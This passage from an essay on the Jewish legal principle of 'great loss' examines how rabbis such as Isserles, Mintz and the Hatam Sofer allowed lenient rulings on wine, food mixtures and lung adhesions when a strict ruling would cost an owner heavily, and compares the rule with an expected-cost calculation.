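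He also made a weaker objection, that the leniency may not apply to wine the owner can still sell, because the financial risk is then lower. But Isserles wrote in Hebrew that the loss on wine is great "even if he can sell it". The English translation in Klapper's essay obscures this, because its wording, "you can even sell it", reads like permission to sell.

### Bones in the pot

Isserles also uses great loss to decide a dispute about arithmetic. When forbidden food falls into permitted food, the mixture is permitted if there is sixty times as much permitted food. *Semicha-Basar Bechalav-Chapter 92-Taaruvos of Basar Bechalav*, a study guide to the laws of mixtures, explains that sixty is an estimate of the ratio at which nobody can taste the forbidden food.

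Suppose a forbidden piece, made up of 10 units of meat and 6 of bone, falls into a stew containing 595 units of permitted food. Nullifying the meat takes 600 units. Under Karo's code, in the text on Sefaria, the forbidden piece's bone counts toward the permitted side, which brings the total to 601, so the stew is permitted. Stricter authorities do not count the bone, which leaves the stew 5 units short. Isserles allows people to rely on the lenient count when the strict one would cause too great a loss.

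The cook cannot add another 5 units of broth, because the law forbids diluting a prohibited food on purpose. Some authorities relax even this rule when the loss would be great, at least in Sephardi practice.

Here the lenient and strict counts differ by only a few units, but under the strict count the whole stew is lost. A rule about quantities always produces cases like this, where a small shortfall causes the same loss as a large one.

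### Adhesions on the lung

Lung adhesions involved far more money, since an owner could lose an entire ox over one strand of tissue. Ashkenazi examiners developed a test in which they rubbed the strand between their fingers. If it dissolved, they concluded it was only mucus and permitted the animal. According to *Maximizing Allowances* (Fram, 2025), the practice was reportedly widespread in the German lands by the late thirteenth century. Karo wrote that anyone who uses this test is like someone who feeds other Jews forbidden meat. He recorded gentler tests, such as lifting the strand slightly with a finger to see whether it breaks, but restricted them to animals owned by a Jew. He does not explain the restriction there, but it makes sense if the concern is loss, since a Jew can decline to buy a non-Jew's doubtful ox.

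Isserles's gloss, which Fram translates, treats three kinds of case separately. For ordinary adhesions, he calls rubbing a great leniency but says that nobody should stop people from doing it, because the whole region does and has authorities to rely on. The owner does not need to show any loss. Irregular adhesions join parts of the lung that do not normally touch, and everyone accepts the Talmud's ruling that they make the animal a *tereifa*. Isserles thought that examiners should not rub these, although the custom in Krakow, where he lived, was to rub them all. He concluded that his stricter view should be followed except in a case of great loss. For calves, lambs and kids, the custom in Krakow was to forbid every animal with an adhesion, because in young animals even a real adhesion is soft enough to rub away. He mentions no exception for loss there.

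Great loss therefore determines the ruling only for irregular adhesions in grown cattle. The custom about young animals suggests a reason for this limit. A test that cannot distinguish a real adhesion from mucus is no more reliable when the loss is larger.

Rabbi Solomon Luria, a contemporary of Isserles, defended rubbing without mentioning money. The Rashba had written that no scholar anywhere was known to permit it. Luria replied, in a passage that the Shach quotes, that not having heard of something proves nothing. He thought the test was sound because a real adhesion only gets harder when rubbed. But he had heard that examiners in some communities rubbed with a thick wet cloth, and he said that they were certainly feeding people forbidden meat. In the nineteenth century, according to OU Kosher's *But Is It Glatt Kosher?*, Rabbi Chaim of Volozhin complained similarly about examiners who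 used a strong fingernail. The possible loss of an ox gives everyone involved a reason to want the strand to come off, which may be why Isserles insists on a God-fearing examiner.

*Individualized Halakha* claims that customs about adhesions differed largely because some places had no non-Jewish buyers for rejected animals. The Hebrew passage on Sefaria says only that "it seems" so and names no communities. Isserles's resale rule gives the claim some support. Outside the laws of wine, an owner who can sell a forbidden animal at a good price has no great loss, so irregular adhesions should have been permitted more often where buyers were scarce. But Luria's defence complicates the claim, because Ashkenazi communities believed that the rubbing test worked and used it on ordinary adhesions whether or not they had buyers.

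A shortage of meat did not always persuade a rabbi to be lenient. In 1807 a small Sephardi community that accepted only a few kinds of adhesion was running short of meat, and a visitor recommended testing the other kinds with lukewarm water. The University of Toronto's *PEH948*, a summary of the responsum, reports that Solomon Jessurun refused to change the custom. The proposal would have changed the community's practice for every future animal rather than making an exception for one owner.

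Examiners still test lungs with water. Melamed writes in *Between Man and God* that air bubbles show the lung has a hole, and that an animal whose lung produces none is kosher. Sephardim and some Ashkenazim still reject any animal with an adhesion, though Melamed considers the lenient view the primary one.

### Many cheap items, several owners and later buyers

All these cases involve one owner and one valuable item. *Judaism need not be expensive* (Torczyner, 2014), a lecture in a series on great loss, raises three harder questions: whether many inexpensive items add up to a great loss, how to treat a loss that several owners share, and whether a merchant may sell to others what a rabbi permitted because of the merchant's own loss.

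The answer to the first question depends on how the loss is measured. If it is measured as a fraction, the number of items doesn't matter, since losing a quarter of the value of each of a hundred jugs is the same as losing a quarter of the value of the whole stock. Read literally, Isserles's container rule treats the hundred jugs as a hundred small losses, even if they hold as much wine as several barrels. *Har HaCarmel*'s measure would add the losses together if one dealer owned all the jugs, but if they belonged to a hundred households, probably none of the losses would count as great.

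One of the Talmudic passages that Torczyner lists, Pesachim 30a, concerns such a widely shared expense. Rav had ruled that Jews must break the pots in which they had cooked leavened food before Passover, so every household needed new ones. Samuel warned the pot sellers that unless they charged fair prices, he would publicly teach Rabbi Shimon's lenient view, which allowed people to keep their old pots. No family stood to lose much, but Samuel evidently cared about the total. However, the story is a poor precedent for the great-loss rule because Samuel already agreed with Rabbi Shimon. According to the Talmud, he had kept quiet only because Rav was the local authority.

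Shared ownership causes a further problem for *Har HaCarmel*. If four partners own a barrel of wine and only one of them is poor, the loss is great for him and small for the others. The rabbi must then either permit the wine to all four because one is poor, or permit it to him and forbid it to the others.

In an Amsterdam case, a new slaughterer who did not know the strict local custom passed an animal with irregular threads on its lung. By the time anyone noticed, on a Friday afternoon, the meat had gone out to several shops and households. University of Toronto's *PEH081* reports that Jona Abarbanel let the matter rest because of the hour and because the meat was already so widely distributed. The summary does not mention great loss, and no single buyer could have lost very much. He seems to have acted to avoid disrupting all of them at once just before the Sabbath.

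In practice, a leniency granted to a merchant must normally extend to his customers. A wine dealer loses money because he cannot sell his barrel to Jews, so if a rabbi permitted the wine to him alone, he would still lose most of its value. The same is true of a butcher with an ox. Karo also permits the wine left in the barrel without limiting who may drink it. The difficulty is that a customer could buy a different bottle and lose nothing. Mintz's duty of explanation does not help a customer who would rather be strict, because the rabbi owes it only to the person who asked him.

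## Why a loss can change the ruling, and what kind of decision rule this is

The customer who buys the dealer's barrel drinks the same wine that a rabbi would have forbidden in a jug. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *A Look at Leniency and Stringency and at Halakhic Ruling*, explains the difficulty with the familiar story of a poor woman who brings a rabbi a doubtful chicken. If the rabbi thinks the chicken is permitted, he should permit it to everyone. If he thinks it is a *tereifa*, her poverty should make no difference, because nobody may eat a *tereifa* to save money. He can help her only because some other authority would have permitted the chicken, and it is not obvious why that should matter if he thinks that authority was wrong.

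In *The Human and Social Factor in Halakha*, Lichtenstein (2002) asks how the same rabbi can give two answers to one question. He denies that human need can simply outweigh the law, and compares this with the view of John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century Catholic theologian, who wrote that it would be better for millions to starve than for one soul to commit a single venial sin. Lichtenstein calls this harsh, but thinks it follows from Newman's premises. If worldly and eternal goods cannot be measured on one scale, no amount of money makes up for a sin, and any exception has to come from within the law.

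Lichtenstein finds two places in halakha where a loss can change the ruling. Some needs, including financial hardship, are legal factors in their own right, so a poor owner's case differs legally from a rich owner's. Halakha also tolerates more than one opinion, which gives a decisor some latitude even when two cases are formally alike. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Before Sinai*, a lecture that summarises him, lists great loss under the legal factors and treats reliance on rejected minority opinions separately. This form of the rule needs both a great loss and a lenient minority opinion, because neither would be enough alone.

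### Returning to the baseline law

Judah Mintz wrote in a responsum that a rich man on the eve of the Sabbath has the same standing as a poor man all year. He explained that a great scholar sometimes forbids, for a side reason, something he leans towards thinking is entirely permitted. The scholar permits it if the person asking is poor or if the Sabbath is near. Mintz added that rabbis customarily cited poverty when explaining such rulings to the poor, and the honour of the Sabbath when explaining them to those who asked just before it.

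Isserles cites this responsum in the introduction to *Torat Chatat*, his book on the food laws, because he feared readers would suspect him of bending the rules. Wherever he ruled leniently because of great loss, for a poor person in an important matter, or for the Sabbath, he considered the thing fully permitted by baseline law. Later authorities had added the strictness, and he set it aside in times of need.

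On this account nobody permits anything forbidden, because the chicken was kosher all along. The strict ruling is an added stringency, which most people can afford but the poor woman cannot. It also makes sense for consequences to matter here, since they matter to added stringencies generally. Moses Hayyim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century moralist whom Berkovits includes among his sources, advised the pious to heed even a lone strict authority whose reasoning seems sound. But he also told them to weigh every such practice by its results and give it up if it does more harm than good.

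The explanation fits the case of the wedding guests who recited the evening Shema after dawn, at least as the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard modern commentary on Karo's code, interprets the law. The Torah allows the prayer until sunrise, because some people are still in bed then. The Sages withheld credit from anyone who delayed that long without an excuse, but this penalty did not apply to the guests. Maimonides is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because he mentions no penalty and writes that a person who recites the Shema after dawn has not fulfilled the obligation unless something like illness or drunkenness prevented him from reciting it earlier.

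Niddah 9b also fits fairly well. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi had already ruled like Rabbi Eliezer before he remembered how many sages disagreed, so he presumably found the lenient view convincing. In Berkovits's summary, Mintz similarly says that a decisor who privately favours leniency normally defers to the other authorities but follows his own view when the loss is great. But deferring to a majority is an ordinary legal rule, so it is an odd example of an added stringency.

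Abraham bases his main objection on the case of the Hanukkah lamp in Shabbat 45a. According to the Talmud, Rav agreed with Rabbi Yehuda, who forbade moving the lamp, yet relied on Rabbi Shimon. If Isserles's explanation applied there, Rav should have held that the law follows Rabbi Shimon and that people are strict only out of caution. Rashi's comment that moving the lamp is forbidden when there is no danger also suggests a real prohibition.

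Some of Isserles's own rulings also do not match his introduction. His gloss on judges allows a rabbi to rely on a lesser scholar against a greater one when the loss is great, and does not require the rabbi to agree with the lesser scholar. The introduction may sincerely describe how he wrote one book without explaining the Talmudic formula.

### A condition in the Sages' decrees

Rabbi Moses Sofer (1762–1839), known as the Hatam Sofer, explained why a loss can change the ruling by looking at how the Sages made their decrees. In a responsum included as number 122 in the collection of his father-in-law, Akiva Eiger, he writes that the Sages did not normally vary the strictness of their decrees with circumstances. He adds that where at least one authority would have permitted the act altogether, they stipulated from the start that people could rely on him in pressing circumstances.

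The Shach had already argued that the Sages could relax their own decrees. The Hatam Sofer adds that they made disagreement a condition of the exception, which explains why the ruling must be disputed. As Abraham points out, the trouble that Rav's students faced would not have justified relaxing an undisputed rabbinic prohibition, so the disagreement must play a part.

This deals with Abraham's objection about the lamp, because Rav could believe that Rabbi Yehuda was right about what the decree covered and still apply the exception that came with it. The retroactive impurity in Niddah 9b was also a rabbinic decree. The evening Shema is a Torah commandment, so that case fits only if the Torah left the hours for reciting it to the Sages, as Karo held.

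But none of the three stories mentions such a stipulation. The Hatam Sofer would also have to add that the stipulation covered only open disputes. Otherwise it does not explain why one cannot rely on the lenient view once the law is settled.

A gloss on the Taz's commentary to the marriage laws suggests a simpler explanation, that the majority may have meant to forbid the act only in ordinary times. If people knew for certain that the majority also forbade it in an emergency, they could not rely on the individual at all. Niddah 9b gives this some support, since Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues accepted the lenient ruling for the girl of Hitlo. The Ravyah, a medieval German authority, argued similarly about dry palm branches on Sukkot. When someone cited townspeople who handed down their branches to their grandchildren, the Sages replied that what people do in pressing circumstances proves nothing.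 The Ravyah took this as a concession that dry branches are acceptable in such circumstances. But if everyone agreed about emergencies, it is strange that the Talmud names one sage as worthy to rely upon.

### When the decisor is unsure

The *Prisha*, a commentary by Isserles's student Joshua Falk, explains that Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg permitted poured wine only when the loss was great because he was unsure of the law. Falk adds that the Tosafot likewise allowed people to rely on Rabbeinu Tam in such a case.

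Doubt alone does not produce that ruling. The ban on a non-Jew's wine is rabbinic, and people may normally be lenient when a rabbinic rule is in doubt, even when only a cup of wine is at stake.

Abraham, in *A Look at Leniency and Stringency and Halachic Ruling*, the next column in his series, offers a way to fill the gap. He thinks rabbinic doubts are themselves treated leniently to limit people's losses, because the Torah spares the money of Israel. His evidence is a rule about prohibitions that will soon expire. An egg laid on a festival may not be eaten until the festival ends. Someone who is unsure whether an egg was laid that day also has to wait, even though the doubt is rabbinic. He loses almost nothing by waiting, so he has no reason to take the risk. In the same way, Rabbi Meir could ask an owner who was in doubt to give up a cup of wine without asking him to give up a barrel.

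Falk's explanation works for Rabbi Meir, who was undecided, but not for Rav, who had his own view about the lamp. It works for Niddah 9b only on the Chazon Ish's reading, in which Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's teachers had left the question open.

### A second opinion that remains available

Abraham himself proposes that a decisor can be sure of his view and still recognise that other qualified authorities disagree. When he rules leniently in an emergency, he is in effect telling the questioner that she could have asked one of them and may rely on the answer that authority would have given. The woman's poverty does not change the decisor's own opinion that the chicken is not kosher.

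Abraham finds support in another responsum of the Hatam Sofer, as quoted by Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem. The Torah forbids putting a stumbling block before the blind, which includes helping someone else to sin. But the Hatam Sofer allowed a strict person to give food he considered forbidden to someone who followed the lenient authorities, even if the strict person was certain that those authorities were mistaken. Auerbach added a case in which two qualified sages debate a rabbinic matter and the questioner then asks what to do. Even the sage who forbids it should tell him that in rabbinic disputes people may follow the lenient side. But Auerbach limited this to rabbinic law and seems to have treated the dispute as a doubt, so his case supports Abraham less than the Hatam Sofer's does.

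If the lenient opinion is a legitimate option, though, it is hard to see why people can use it only in an emergency. Abraham suggests that in ordinary cases there is no dilemma, so the decisor has no reason to list the alternatives. This is not very convincing, because someone who would lose only a jug of wine would also like to hear that an authority permits drinking it, and under the rule of great loss he cannot rely on that opinion.

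Shilat's reading of Rabbi Kook better explains why a loss can change the ruling. If the Sages required strictness only to stop people from shopping for lenient rulings, they had little reason to require it when someone faced a serious loss and was not just looking for convenience.

In his lecture *Learning and Rulings*, Abraham also admits that his account covers only disputes that no body with binding authority has decided. Once the Talmud has ruled for the school of Hillel, a rabbi has no reason to offer anyone the school of Shammai's opinion. Abraham therefore concedes that he has not yet explained how people could rely on Rabbi Shimon in a dispute that was already decided. Niddah 9b reduces the problem, since it allows such reliance only where the law has not been settled, and the question of the lamp may still have been open in Rav's day. Even then, Abraham's account cannot justify using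 Rabbi Shimon's view after the law was settled.

The choice between these explanations affects when a rabbi can rule leniently. The Hatam Sofer's condition best fits the stories about the lamp and the loaves, but it cannot justify relaxing a Torah prohibition. The Taz relaxed one for beer made from new grain, and his ruling needs a justification closer to Shilat's account. Under Isserles's explanation, the type of prohibition matters less than whether the rabbi already thought the act was permitted.

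### Comparison with expected cost

No halakhic source discussed here uses numbers to weigh the risk of a sin against the owner's loss. A made-up example shows where a rabbi who did so would reach a different ruling from the one the rule gives.

Let *p* be the probability that the strict view is right, *C* the harm of a transgression, and *L* the loss if the rabbi forbids the wine. If he permits it, a transgression occurs only if the strict view is right, so the expected harm is *p* × *C*. If he forbids it, the owner loses *L* whichever view is right. To minimise expected harm, the rabbi should permit the wine when *pC* is less than *L*. With *p* = 0.7 and *C* = 100, the threshold is 70. He would forbid the wine if the loss were 60 and permit it if the loss were 80, although in both cases he thinks the strict view is more likely to be right.

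Under the halakhic rule, as in the formula, the loss changes what the owner may do but leaves the probability at 0.7. Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues made much the same point when they said that a ruling given in pressing circumstances proves nothing.

The thresholds are quite different, as the table shows for a rabbinic prohibition with *C* fixed at 100. The probabilities are invented. The last column follows the broad version of the rule, in which a majority does not by itself settle a dispute.

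| State of the dispute | Minimising expected cost | Halakhic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal authorities, *p* = 0.5 | Permit if *L* is above 50 | Permit at any loss |
| One against a few, *p* = 0.7 | Permit if *L* is above 70 | Permit if the loss is great |
| One against many, *p* = 0.9 | Permit if *L* is above 90 | Permit if the loss is great |
| Settled law, taken as *p* = 1 | Permit if *L* is above 100 | Forbid at any loss |

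Under the formula, the required loss rises steadily as the strict view becomes more probable. The halakhic rule sets one threshold, a great loss, whether the lenient authority is slightly or heavily outnumbered. A decisor who follows *Har HaCarmel* and judges each loss for himself could soften this by requiring a larger loss when the lenient opinion is weak, but *Har HaCarmel* lists only the time and the owner as factors to consider.

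The difference is largest for settled law. At *p* = 1 the formula still permits the wine once the loss exceeds 100, which means committing a certain transgression because avoiding it would cost too much. The halakhic rule forbids this, even for a scholar who privately suspects that the settled ruling was mistaken. If he put *p* at 0.9, he still could not rely on the lenient opinion.

Torah prohibitions cause another problem, because the Shach would not permit them on a lone opinion however great the loss. Making *C* infinite would not represent this correctly, since even the slightest chance of a transgression would then be enough to forbid something, and halakha does not work like that. A reader of Abraham's columns points out that the Talmud's sages ate dairy foods because most cows have no fatal defects, although a few do. Abraham's explanation is that a person must give up all his money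 rather than violate a Torah prohibition, so financial loss has no weight against one, even when the possible sin is small or unlikely.

The formula also assumes that *C* and *L* are in the same units, an assumption Newman rejected. The great-loss rule never requires putting a monetary value on a sin. If the dispute or the prohibition does not qualify for the leniency, the rabbi forbids the wine without asking what it cost.

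### The wish to permit

A rabbi who knows that a strict ruling will ruin someone has a reason to find the lenient opinion more convincing than it is. Some rabbis openly said that such pressures affected how hard they looked for a leniency. Lichtenstein quotes Rabbi Chaim of Volozhin on *agunot*, women who cannot remarry because their husbands are missing or will not divorce them. Before he had to decide real cases, Rabbi Chaim did not favour the leniencies his analysis suggested. Once the whole region depended on his consent, he felt obliged to do all he could to free these women to remarry.

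*Mas'et Binyamin*, the responsa of the Polish rabbi Benjamin Slonik, defends the same practice, but only for *agunot*. In every other area, Slonik praised colleagues who refused to rule until the law was clear. Yet when he went blind in old age and learned that Karo barred blind men from being called up to the Torah reading, he set out to discover why Karo had "done this to me". Readers have good reason to check his arguments carefully because he had a personal interest in the answer, though that interest does not make them wrong.

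The published record may also make rabbis seem more lenient than they were. Lichtenstein reports Rabbi Avraham Schapira's remark that the classic responsa writers were probably among the more lenient rabbis, because people avoid taking their questions to strict ones.

Mintz's condition that the rabbi must already lean towards permission would keep him from inventing a leniency for the occasion, but nobody else can verify what he thought before the poor man asked. The requirement of a recorded dissenting opinion is easier to check. It still leaves room for abuse, because lenient opinions on a great many questions have accumulated over the centuries. This is why Isserles forbids a judge to follow whichever authority he pleases.

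Abraham would take much of the decision away from the rabbi. He compares the rabbi to a doctor, who explains the options and their risks and lets the patient choose. The poor woman should hear that some authorities permit her chicken and others forbid it, what the rules of doubt are, and what counts as pressing circumstances. She then decides whether her situation qualifies. Abraham makes exceptions for questioners who are in no state to decide, but he considers it dishonest for a rabbi to tell one person that a chicken is kosher and another that it is not. His approach solves the difficulty *Har HaCarmel* left, that a rabbi cannot fully know what a loss means to the person who bears it, though it also gives the decision to the person who stands to lose the money.

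The rule that emergency rulings set no precedent should at least keep a doubtful leniency from spreading to other cases, but it did not always do so. Isserles, for example, turned Isserlein's tentative suggestion about saleable wine into a rule.
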